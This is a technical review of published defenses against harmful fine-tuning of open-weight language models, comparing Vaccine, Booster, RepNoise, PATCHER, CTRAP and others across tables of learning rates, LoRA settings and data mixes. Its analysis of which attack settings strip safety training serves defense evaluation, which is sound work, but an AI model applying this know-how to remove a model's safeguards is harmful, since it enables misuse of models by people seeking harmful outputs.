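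The longer attack, on GSM8K, does not consistently produce the smaller gain. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of attaching LoRA adapters. With their standard method, Vaccine lowers the score by 8.2 points on GSM8K (from 77.6% to 69.4%) and by 6.8 points on film reviews (from 55.7% to 48.9%). The film-review scores in this experiment are close to those for the stated 10% harmful data, whereas the comparison just described is one of those that appear to use 5%.

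The GSM8K attack does produce a more harmful model. The model with Vaccine had a harmfulness score of 43.8% before fine-tuning, about 48% after the film-review attack and 69.4% after the GSM8K attack. Some of this difference may come from the task, since film-review training teaches the model to answer in one word. Huang and colleagues saw an unaligned model, trained only on film reviews, answer harmful questions with single words, which the moderation model classed as harmless. GSM8K answers are worked solutions, so training on them doesn't encourage such short replies.

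The Booster experiments on GSM8K use much shorter attacks, of 1,000 to 4,000 steps, and most of the gains grow with the attack. As the undefended score rises from 10.6% to 58.6%, Vaccine's gain increases from 9.4 to 21.7 points and Lisa's from 6.2 to 48.8. Booster's gain reaches 23.5 points with 1,500 examples and falls to 20.1 with 2,000. These results are consistent with the film-review curve, where gains also grew until the undefended model approached its ceiling. In the GSM8K experiments, the undefended score is still climbing steeply at the end, rising 17 points with the last increase in attack length.

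On GSM8K, Lisa keeps the harmful score at or below 10% at every attack size tested. Huang and colleagues also combined Booster with Lisa, which kept the score between 1.4% and 2.1% across the same attacks. In the largest attack, the combination's accuracy on the math problems is 16.1%, compared with 19.3% for the undefended model. A provider that controls the fine-tuning run may accept that loss of accuracy. But an attacker who has the weights would train without Lisa, leaving only Booster, which has a harmful score of 38.5% in the same attack.

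### What the data experiments leave out

The papers on Vaccine, Lisa and Booster keep the attacker's learning rate fixed and report no sweep of the number of epochs, even in their appendices. They test the defenses' own settings far more thoroughly. For Booster, for example, Huang and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths and six sizes of the simulated harmful step, all against the default attack.

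The closest thing to an experiment on the number of epochs is Booster's 100-epoch test on AlpacaEval, which uses only 70 harmful examples, each presented 100 times. Booster lowers the harmful score from 40.7% to 36.7%, its smallest reduction on any of its four tasks. Vaccine raises the score to 43.4%, and Lisa lowers it to 14.3%. A ceiling cannot explain the results for Booster and Vaccine, because the undefended model's score is far below 75%. But the task and the number of epochs both changed, so the cause is uncertain.

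More data cannot substitute for a higher learning rate, as the original tests of RepNoise show. Rosati and colleagues tested every combination of three learning rates and two amounts of purely harmful data. They compared RepNoise with Vaccine, adversarial loss and Security Vectors. Adversarial loss trains the model to make larger errors on harmful answers while preserving its ordinary abilities. Security Vectors, a fine-tuning-stage defense, attaches an adapter already trained on harmful data and freezes it during the attack, so there is little harmful behavior left to learn. Harmfulness scores range from 0 to 1.

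| Learning rate and harmful examples | Undefended | Vaccine | Adversarial loss | Security Vectors | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 3×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 6×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 6×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 8×10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
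| 8×10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Vaccine helps against the weakest attack but hardly at all against stronger ones, whether they use more data or a higher learning rate. For Security Vectors, ten times as much harmful data raises the score by only 0.01 at the lowest learning rate, 3×10⁻⁵, but increasing the learning rate less than threefold, with the data held at 1,000 examples, raises it by 0.45. An experiment that varied only the amount of data at the lowest rate would have made this defense look almost perfectly robust.

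A defense can also withstand a higher learning rate but weaken when the attacker uses more data. Rosati and colleagues froze some of the model's layers while applying RepNoise. With the last layer frozen, the model scores 0.08 after the weakest attack and 0.09 when the learning rate doubles, but 0.67 when the data grow tenfold. Evaluators therefore have to vary both the learning rate and the amount of data, because they cannot tell in advance which will expose a weakness.

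Doubling the learning rate can overturn a result. In a separate experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained models to continue toxic text, using 351 examples for four epochs. The model defended with adversarial loss scored 0.00 for toxicity at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵. At 6×10⁻⁵ it scored 0.77, slightly worse than the undefended model's 0.74.

RepNoise does not weaken noticeably in these tables. Its gain is at least 0.59 in every attack except the weakest, where the undefended model's score leaves less room for a gain. These results are the best evidence in these papers that an alignment-stage defense can withstand a larger budget, though they cover a limited range. Rosati and colleagues state that stronger attacks found by a thorough search over training settings still succeed, and they list higher learning rates and more data as the main ways to defeat the method. Harmless training can also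 weaken RepNoise. After one epoch on CACAPO, a dataset for turning structured data into text, it scores 0.27 under the weakest attack instead of 0.08.

By 2024, researchers had identified the learning rate as a central part of testing defenses. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* names it, together with the number of samples or epochs, as the first measure of an attack's strength, ahead of batch size and optimizer. Huang and colleagues say that the same paper's conditions for a successful defense guided the design of Vaccine, but they do not report the learning-rate sweep that the paper recommends.

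In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that later work had broken RepNoise and TAR, and describe the successful attacks as "corner attack cases". They argue, reasonably, that research on alignment-stage defenses should continue even if such defenses face unpredictable attacks. But "corner" is a poor description of a change in learning rate. Doubling the rate from 3×10⁻⁵ to 6×10⁻⁵ tripled the harmfulness score of Security Vectors in the 1,000-example test, and both values are ordinary settings for fine-tuning a model of this size.

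## What happens when the attacker raises the learning rate or trains every weight?

In the default tests of Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, the attack trains a LoRA adapter at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵. An attacker who has the weights can change both the learning rate and which weights are trained. Evaluators need to study the two settings together, because a learning rate that does almost nothing with an adapter can do severe damage when the attack trains every weight.

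*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* compares the two most directly and introduces PATCHER, an alignment-stage defense aimed at full-parameter attacks. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps, compared with Booster's single simulated step, and records how much each weight changed. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers, both with its current weights and with the recorded changes added to them. It repeats this cycle 15 times. The theory is that a longer simulated attack better approximates a real one.

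### A full-parameter attack at the usual learning rate

The PATCHER team started from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model without built-in safeguards, and taught it to follow basic instructions. They aligned one copy with ordinary safety training to serve as the undefended reference, and others with Vaccine, Booster, TAR and PATCHER. They then attacked each copy by fine-tuning it on 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 800 GSM8K mathematics problems, updating every weight for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵.

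By most measures, this attack is no larger than the default attack on Booster. The learning rate and the number of steps are the same, and the model trains on harmful examples 1,600 times instead of 2,000. The main change is that the attack trains all of the weights, though it also uses twice as many distinct harmful examples.

The team repeated the attack with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 700 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and two other collections, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. A judge model, Qwen3-Max, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three collections, and includes two larger models that the team attacked in the same way.

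| Defense | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 51.1 | 54.4 | 76.8 |
| Vaccine | 64.3 | 60.4 | 80.8 |
| Booster | 54.9 | 53.4 | 76.8 |
| TAR | 88.1 | 88.1 | 73.9 |
| PATCHER | 20.9 | 28.2 | 46.0 |

Vaccine left all three models more harmful than ordinary safety training did, and Booster made no clear difference. PATCHER lowered the attack success rate by 26 to 31 percentage points.

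The team that reported these results has its own defense and retrained the competing ones itself. It did tune them, trying eight settings for Vaccine and 16 combinations for Booster. The TAR results are harder to accept. TAR raised the success rate from 51.1% to 88.1%, so its training probably went wrong. The team limited TAR to 250 rounds of training to match the other defenses' budgets. For Llama3-8B, the team ran out of memory and used the checkpoint that TAR's developers had released, which did slightly better than the undefended model. The results on the two smaller models are therefore weak evidence about TAR as its developers intended it.

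The result for Vaccine has some independent support. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) also retrained Vaccine and Booster to compare them with a new defense called BECON. They attacked Llama-2-7B through LoRA at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, using film reviews mixed with 20% harmful data. Vaccine again made the model more harmful, raising the harmful score from 36.3% without a defense to 44.2%, but Booster lowered it to 14.3%. Booster's failure in the PATCHER experiments could therefore come from the full-parameter attack or from the way the PATCHER team retrained it.

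The size of PATCHER's advantage depends on the judge. When the team rescored the Qwen2.5-1.5B answers with four other judge models, the success rate without a defense fell from 51.1% to between 13.5% and 21.6%, and PATCHER's gain shrank to between 3 and 6 points. PATCHER still came first under every judge, and Vaccine and Booster both did at least 11 points worse than no defense.

A student also labelled 650 of the answers by hand. The student marked 137 as harmful and Qwen3-Max marked 139, but only 108 answers were marked harmful by both. Judged by the student's labels, Qwen3-Max was wrong about roughly one in five of the answers it flagged. Those errors would distort the comparison if they fell more often on some defenses than on others, so the ranking is more reliable than the 30-point gain.

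### Combining the two changes

The PATCHER team also attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B through LoRA and at higher learning rates. The table again gives average attack success rates in percent.

| Weights trained | Learning rate | Undefended | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1×10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 16.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 67.5 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 1×10⁻⁵ | 8.9 | 51.0 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
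| LoRA, rank 128 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 73.9 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 63.3 |
| All | 1×10⁻⁵ | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
| All | 2×10⁻⁵ | 57.3 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 44.7 |
| All | 5×10⁻⁵ | 79.9 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 64.4 |
| All | 1×10⁻⁴ | 70.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 59.1 |

With rank-32 LoRA and a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, the same values as in the default attack on Booster, the attack succeeds on 0.4% of prompts against Booster and only 1.3% against the undefended model. It is therefore too weak on this model to test any defense. Raising the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁵ increases the success rate against Booster to 62.7%.

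Either change alone produces most of the increase in the attacker's success rate. For the undefended model at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, training every weight instead of a rank-32 LoRA adapter raises the success rate from 1.3% to 51.1%. Keeping the adapter but raising the learning rate to 5×10⁻⁵ raises it to 67.5%, and making both changes raises it to 79.9%. Full-parameter training therefore adds about 50 percentage points over LoRA at the lower learning rate, but only about 12 at the higher one.

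LoRA can do more damage than full-parameter training. Against Vaccine, at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, LoRA reaches 78.7% at rank 32 and 80.9% at rank 128, while full-parameter training reaches 68.3%. Both LoRA scores are also slightly above the highest score full-parameter training reaches at any learning rate in the table. An evaluator who tested Vaccine only with full-parameter attacks would have missed the most successful attack here.

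Raising the learning rate can also weaken an attack. When the rate goes from 5×10⁻⁵ to 1×10⁻⁴, the success rate of full-parameter attacks falls by about 10 points for the undefended model, 13 for Booster and 5 for PATCHER, but rises by 9 for Vaccine. Large updates may be damaging the models' ability to write complete answers, as they did in the RepNoise experiments at 5×10⁻⁴, but this is a guess because the paper reports no measure of usefulness for these runs. The most damaging rate differs between defenses, so a comparison at any single rate will favor some of them.

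Small differences in the table mean little. The full-parameter results above 1×10⁻⁵ probably come from single runs, since the paper gives no spread for them and each underlying score for these four models corresponds to a whole number of prompts. The choice of prompts alone gives each average a standard error of about 2 points. Retraining adds more variation. In the main experiment, Booster's scores on the individual prompt collections had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points across seeds. Booster's 82.4% at 5×10⁻⁵ is therefore indistinguishable from the undefended model's 79.9%. Vaccine's apparent gain of 11.6 points at that rate is larger, but Vaccine beats the undefended model in only that one of the eight attacks.

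The table also doesn't show whether the retrained Booster ever worked, since it never clearly beats the undefended model. In the one setting where other researchers have found Booster effective, LoRA at 1×10⁻⁵, the attack is too weak to show a benefit. The experiments show that this version of Booster fails against stronger attacks, but not that a working version lost its protection when the attack got stronger.

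### How specific is PATCHER's protection?

PATCHER's default test favors the defense because the test attack uses the same settings as the defense's simulated attacks: the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, a batch size of 4 and harmful examples from BeaverTails. When the team changed one of the test settings, the defense's gain usually shrank.

| Change to the default attack | Undefended | PATCHER | Gain |
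|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 | 30.2 |
| Learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ | 57.3 | 44.7 | 12.6 |
| Cosine schedule | 39.8 | 28.0 | 11.8 |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7 | 44.9 | 10.8 |
| Muon optimizer | 7.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) in place of GSM8K | 48.8 | 42.8 | 6.0 |

Doubling the learning rate raises the attack's success rate by only 6 points against the undefended model, but more than doubles it against PATCHER, from about 21% to about 45%. Switching to RMSProp, an older relative of Adam, has nearly the same effect. Most of these results probably come from single runs too, but the increase against PATCHER is far larger than the differences between seeds in the main experiment.

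The team concludes that Muon, a newer optimizer, poses no threat to PATCHER because the attack succeeds only 4.0% of the time. But it succeeds only 7.1% of the time on the undefended model, which has just ordinary safety training, so the attack barely works even without PATCHER. Different optimizers need different learning rates, and the paper does not state the rate used for Muon. If the team kept it at 1×10⁻⁵, the result may show only that this rate is too low.

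PATCHER's gain also depends on the ordinary examples in the attacker's file. It falls to 6 points when these are general instructions instead of mathematics problems. The team suggests that general instructions resemble the harmful examples more closely, so training on them interferes more with what the model learned from PATCHER. The gain also falls, to about 9 points, when the harmful examples come from a dataset called Toxic-DPO instead of BeaverTails.

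PATCHER remains the best of the tested defenses in most of these attacks, and its gain of 15.5 points at the most damaging full-parameter rate is too large to dismiss as noise. But the attack still succeeds 64.4% of the time, so PATCHER would not protect a published model. The PATCHER team acknowledges that a moderately higher learning rate is a weakness, and proposes simulating attacks with several learning rates and optimizers during training. TAR already varies the learning rate in this way. The team's version of TAR trained against attacks at 2×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁵ and 4×10⁻⁵ and still performed worst, but the doubts about that version make the result poor evidence against the idea.

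### Resistance to harm or resistance to learning?

A defense could lower the attack success rate by making the model hard to train on anything. Because 80% of the attacker's data is math problems, accuracy on GSM8K shows how much ordinary learning took place. The PATCHER paper measures this accuracy after the LoRA attacks.

| LoRA attack | Undefended | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
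| Rank 32, 1×10⁻⁵ | 16.0% | 29.1% | 8.0% | 16.6% |
| Rank 32, 5×10⁻⁵ | 9.0% | 22.1% | 2.4% | 19.1% |
| Rank 128, 1×10⁻⁵ | 16.0% | 27.1% | 4.3% | 20.0% |
| Rank 128, 5×10⁻⁵ | 10.4% | 25.4% | 3.6% | 23.0% |

In the weakest attack, models that learn more mathematics also tend to comply with more harmful requests. The model with Vaccine has the highest accuracy and the highest attack success rate (16.5%), while the model with Booster has the lowest accuracy and the lowest attack success rate (0.4%). Booster's low attack success rate therefore probably reflects a general resistance to learning as well as the weakness of the attack. PATCHER has the same problem to a lesser degree, with an accuracy of 29.6% after full-parameter training but only 16.6% after the rank-32 attack. The team's explanation is that both defenses make the model insensitive to small changes in its weights, so an adapter may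 be too limited to teach it a new task.

This can't be the whole explanation for Booster. At a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, the attack makes the model comply with 62.7% of harmful requests while its mathematics accuracy falls to 2.4%. The model evidently can learn the harmful part of the attacker's data at that rate.

The retrained Booster model may simply have been damaged. After fine-tuning on general instructions, it scored 14.6% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score 25%. The undefended model scored 35.7%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' LoRA test on Llama-2-7B, however, Booster raised accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K from 10.9% to 16.3% while lowering the harmful score from 23.9% to 9.1%. Booster therefore does not always make a model resist ordinary learning,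 but evaluators need to check for this, because a model that learns nothing would look well defended if judged by its harmful score alone.

### The same learning rate can produce very different changes

Learning rates are hard to compare between LoRA attacks because of the multiplier α/r, alpha divided by the rank. The weights in use are

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where W₀ is the original weights and A and B are the thin matrices. In the usual setup, B starts at zero and A starts with small random numbers. An Adam-type optimizer moves each number in B by roughly the learning rate η at each step, so early in training the change in the model's weights is proportional to η × α/r.

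The multiplier is 0.125 in the Booster experiments. Zloczower and colleagues use α = 32 and r = 16, which makes it 2. Both include attacks at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, but the products differ by a factor of 16:

- Booster: 10⁻⁵ × 0.125 = 1.25×10⁻⁶
- Zloczower and colleagues: 10⁻⁵ × 2 = 2×10⁻⁵

To match that attack, Booster's adapter would need a learning rate of about 1.6×10⁻⁴. This conversion is rough because the product BA adds up one term for each unit of rank, and Booster's adapter has twice as many terms. The extra terms could make up for at most a factor of two, which would lower the equivalent rate to 8×10⁻⁵, still eight times the rate in the Booster experiments. The lowest of the three learning rates that Zloczower and colleagues test is therefore a considerably stronger setting than the same number in the Booster paper. Their highest rate, 1×10⁻⁴, is ten times the lowest.

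The conversion depends on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, the multiplier would apply twice, because it scales both the gradient that reaches B and B's effect on the model. The two setups would then differ by a factor of 256.

The same reasoning helps explain why training every weight matters so much at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵. A full-parameter attack with an Adam-type optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, per step. With an adapter, the change in B is scaled by the small numbers in A and by the multiplier, so each of the model's weights initially moves much less than η. An attacker can make up for this by raising either the learning rate or α.

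A paper that reports LoRA's rank and learning rate but omits α leaves out part of the attack's budget, because LoRA multiplies its update by α divided by the rank. The PATCHER paper omits α. When it raises the rank from 32 to 128 at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, the undefended model's attack success rate rises from 1.3% to 8.9%. Readers cannot tell whether α rose with the rank, keeping the multiplier constant, or stayed the same, in which case the attack grew stronger even though the multiplier fell to a quarter.

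### Higher learning rates in other experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested a wider range of learning rates with Booster's adapter settings. Their defense, BECON, uses a penalty much like Booster's. It also reshapes how the model's error on harmful answers changes around the released weights, to try to slow further training. They attacked Llama-2-7B through LoRA with purely harmful data, apparently for five epochs. The table gives harmful scores in percent.

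| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 28.5 | 10.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 56.1 | 9.6 | 35.6 | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 55.8 | 54.5 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 54.1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 54.8 |
| 1×10⁻³ | 54.9 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 54.5 |

At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, the defenses' harmful scores range from 1.0% to 42.6%. At 5×10⁻⁴ and above, they all end between 52% and 58%. Booster and Vaccine go from below 2% to about 35% when the learning rate rises fivefold. Booster's score rose similarly in the PATCHER experiments, which used a different model, scoring method and mix of data. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

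The experiment does not test an undefended model, so the low scores at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ may be due as much to a weak attack as to the defenses. It also uses a single seed, which matters most for RepNoise. At 5×10⁻⁵, RepNoise had an unusual score of 9.6%, but two further seeds gave 46.2% and 42.2%. BECON's scores at the same rate varied by less than 2 points.

The adapter's multiplier is only 0.125, so the learning rates in the lower half of the table are less extreme than they look. At 1×10⁻⁴, where every defense scores at least 47.9%, the product of learning rate and multiplier is 1.25×10⁻⁵. That is less than in the gentlest attack by Zloczower and colleagues, so the failures at this rate do not depend on an extreme attack.

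Nguyen and colleagues also tested BECON against full-parameter attacks and found harmful scores of at most 5.9%, which they describe as robust. These attacks used only 100 harmful examples and learning rates of up to 1×10⁻⁵. The longest ran for five epochs, or about 35 steps if the batch size was 16, as elsewhere in the paper. Without results for an undefended model under the same attack, the low scores are not evidence that BECON can withstand full-parameter training.

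A higher learning rate can also succeed where more steps do not. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of restoring hazardous biology knowledge that developers had removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, 510 steps raised the accuracy of the model with TAR on multiple-choice questions only from 29.0% to 30.7%. At 5×10⁻⁶, about 126 steps raised it to 60.9%. An evaluator who used only the lower rate could have concluded that TAR was highly durable, even after running four times as many steps.

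An attack can be strong without training every weight. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing safeguards against fine-tuning and other tampering, includes a strong LoRA attack that left every tested defense configuration with a StrongREJECT score of at least 0.82. The researchers had tuned some of those configurations against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Under the weaker attack, tuned Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The tuned versions still failed against the strong attack, so poor tuning alone probably does not explain why Booster fails when other researchers test it at higher budgets.

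## What happens when the attacker trains for longer?

An attacker who holds the weights decides how fast and how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues studied the effect of training length by running the same attack on many defended models and testing each one repeatedly during training. Experimenters usually score a model only once, after a training run of preset length, so they cannot tell whether a low score would have lasted.

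### One attack, tested at 21 points

The team used four open-weight chat models of seven to eight billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They applied six defenses to each. Vaccine, VAA and Booster are meant to stop a model from learning harmful behavior, while CTRAP and SDD are meant to make harmful training ruin the model. SAM-unlearning trains a model not to give harmful answers, in a way meant to survive small changes to its weights. Its developers designed it to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to cover all harmful requests.

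The attack trains a LoRA adapter for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, on 9,000 harmful pairs from BeaverTails. The team ran the attack at peak learning rates of 1×10⁻⁵, 3×10⁻⁵ and 1×10⁻⁴, which makes 72 runs on defended models and 12 on their undefended references.

At each of 21 checkpoints, the model answered the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and a judge model gave each answer a StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1. The judge gives partial credit, so an average of 0.5 does not mean that the model fully answered half of the prompts. The team measured capability as the average accuracy on four benchmarks, using only 600 multiple-choice questions in total, so each average has a standard error of about two points. The model only has to pick a letter, so this measure would not detect a loss of fluency in its writing.

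The results apply to these versions of the defenses. For Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-unlearning, the team searched for settings that made the model both safe and capable. It did not search for such settings for Booster or CTRAP, and careful tuning might have made them stronger.

### Every defended model became more harmful

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In one run, the score for Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

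The defenses failed most clearly on Llama-3.1 at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁴. The undefended model ended with a score of 0.528 and the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, so the best defense lowered the final score by only 0.013.

However, "more harmful than at release" is a weak criterion. An increase of 0.022 meets it, but few people would call a model broken because its score rose from 0.01 to 0.03. The criterion also doesn't involve a comparison with the undefended reference, so a defense could keep a model far safer than that reference and still count as one of the 72 failures. The Llama-3.1 comparison avoids this problem, but it covers only one model at the highest learning rate, where all seven versions had probably reached the most harm this attack can cause.

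The average increase, 0.372, is more informative. If about 0.53 is close to the highest score the attack can reach on the other models too, that increase is most of the difference between a safe model's score and an undefended model's.

A final score near 0.53 is unlikely to be the highest a stronger attack could reach, since the strong LoRA attack in *TamperBench* left every defense at 0.82 or above. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because the prompts and training data differ.

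### A model that resisted and models that broke

VAA on Zephyr was the main exception. Its score stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and all three learning rates, although the model was also less capable. VAA gave almost no protection on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, so its success on Zephyr does not show that it is durable in general.

The result might not hold even for another copy of the same model. The team trained one defended copy for each pairing of model and defense, then attacked every copy with the same random seed and the same order of examples. Repeating the experiment may matter for VAA. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different attack and three seeds, the rate of harmful answers from Qwen3-8B defended with VAA rose by 24 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points. The attack must have done serious damage with at least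 one seed and much less with another. Using a single seed is less of a problem for the overall pattern, because all 24 pairings of model and defense moved in the same direction.

In several runs, harmfulness rose only as capability fell, as CTRAP and SDD intend. *SDD* reports that harmful fine-tuning lowered the protected Llama2-7B model's MMLU accuracy from 45.8% to 25.8%, about the level of random guessing, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 45.9%. It also reports that the protection held when the attacker used 20 times as much data.

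A purely harmful file is the most favorable test for such a defense, since nothing in it trains the model to stay capable. In the earlier version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary tasks during the attack. With SDD, the rate of harmful answers then rose by about 70 percentage points on all three models tested, while average accuracy on the capability benchmarks fell by at most 1.6 points. Models defended with CTRAP did not collapse either. Their harmful-answer rate rose by 23 to 38 points, and their accuracy rose slightly. The capability loss under the harmful-only attack therefore depends partly on the attacker's choice of data, and evaluators cannot count it as lasting protection without testing an attack designed to preserve capability.

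### Turning a curve into a score

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that evaluators should score the whole run. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. Their measure, the tamper resistance integral, multiplies safety by capability at each checkpoint and accumulates the product over the run:

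TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt.

Here t is the training step, safety is the error rate on questions about hazardous biology, and capability is the average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The published scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying safety by capability at each step prevents a model from earning a high score by being safe at one step and capable at another.

This score rewards delay, which has some value if each additional step requires more of the attacker's money or time. A run of 500 steps, the length Dahlgren and Muhamed used, requires little of either. An attacker can also save many checkpoints and keep the best one, so a long safe period at the start does not reduce the harm the chosen checkpoint can do.

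Multiplying safety by capability also gives a low score both to a model that becomes harmful but stays capable, which is what the attacker wants, and to one that stays safe but loses its capability. TAR came last of eleven models with a score of 0.145, although its average safety was 0.917, because its average capability was only 0.144. An error rate near 92%, well above the 75% expected from guessing, suggests many invalid answers. Evaluators would need separate safety and capability curves to see whether the model was already damaged at release or broke down during the attack.

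The ranking is also too coarse to separate some of the models. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, a defense that disturbs the model's internal activations during training, scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed used 100 questions per benchmark, so a difference of 0.005 could easily be due to chance. The two scores also come from different base models.

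Repeated testing during the attack showed that safety and capability sometimes recovered for a while before falling again. The last checkpoint is therefore not always the most harmful. Comparing only the released model with the final checkpoint, as was done for the count of 72, misses these temporary recoveries and can understate what an attacker could obtain by stopping earlier.

### How much harmful material the models saw

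The table compares the attack by Zloczower and colleagues with the tests used for four of the defenses in their own papers. The last column gives the step at which the longer attack has presented as many harmful examples as the entire original test.

| Test | Steps | Distinct harmful examples | Harmful presentations | Matched at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA, default | 625 | 100 | 500 | 63 |
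| Booster, default | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Vaccine, default | 4,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 250 |
| CTRAP, largest harmful-only file | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 3,375 |

The new attack differs far more in harmful exposure than in training length. A model that trains on 100 examples 20 times each can memorize them. A set of 9,000 examples covers many more kinds of requests, which probably helps the harmful behavior carry over to new prompts.

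### How much of the damage comes from training longer?

Most of the increase in harmfulness came during the first epoch, which took 1,125 steps, fewer than the default attack on Booster. The purely harmful data and the larger weight updates must therefore account for much of the damage. Running the attack for more steps than the defenses' developers had tried was not the main reason the defenses failed.

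Comparing checkpoints within one run gives stronger evidence that duration matters. The data and training objective stay the same, so an increase between two checkpoints must come from the additional training. But the learning rate changes during the run, warming up and then following a cosine decay. If it decays to zero, as it usually does in such schedules, the three epochs contribute very unequally to the summed learning rate, a rough measure of how far the weights can move.

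| Epoch | Share of steps | Share of summed learning rate | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 54% | 18 |
| 2 | 33% | 39% | 1 |
| 3 | 33% | 7% | 2 |

The third epoch accounts for a third of the steps but only 7% of the possible weight movement. If harmfulness levels off there, the model may have reached its limit, or the learning rate may have become too low to change it much. A run planned for more epochs would keep the learning rate high for longer and might do more damage.

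The schedule also makes the defenses look better early in the run. By step 104, the attack has used only about 1% of its summed learning rate. An attack planned to last 104 steps, with its own warmup and decay, would have used about three times as much by then. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that their early checkpoints are not separate attacks tuned for a small budget. A defended model's low score at step 104 is poor evidence that it would resist a 104-step attack. It is still fair to compare that score with the undefended model's score at the same step, because both runs follow the same schedule.

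Experiments from two of the defense papers help separate the causes. *CTRAP* reports attacks on Gemma2-9B with purely harmful files, a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ and Booster's adapter settings. The table gives harmful scores in percent.

| Harmful examples | Steps | Undefended | Vaccine | Booster | RepNoise | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 400 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 16.4 | 21.2 | 2.5 |
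| 300 | 600 | 43.8 | 36.9 | 47.1 | 39.7 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 800 | 58.2 | 50.4 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 65.5 | 58.0 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 11.3 |

Booster has lost its gain over the undefended model by the time the attacker uses 300 examples, which is only 600 steps at the low learning rate. The Booster and RepNoise columns may be reversed, because a second table in the paper swaps their averages, but both defenses end within three points of the undefended model.

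The harmful share of the data affects how much Booster helps. With 500 examples, 1,000 steps and 25% harmful data, the undefended model scored 28.4% and Booster scored 19.4%, an improvement of 9.0 points. When all the data was harmful, Booster did 1.4 points worse than the undefended model. Both tests used the same learning rate, adapter and number of steps, so a longer run or a higher rate can't explain why Booster lost its advantage.

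CTRAP itself did much better, although its score rose from 2.5% to 11.3% over the last two increases in file size, and the experiment stops just as the defense begins to weaken. The attack by Zloczower and colleagues goes well past that point. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, it left CTRAP as harmful as the other defended models.

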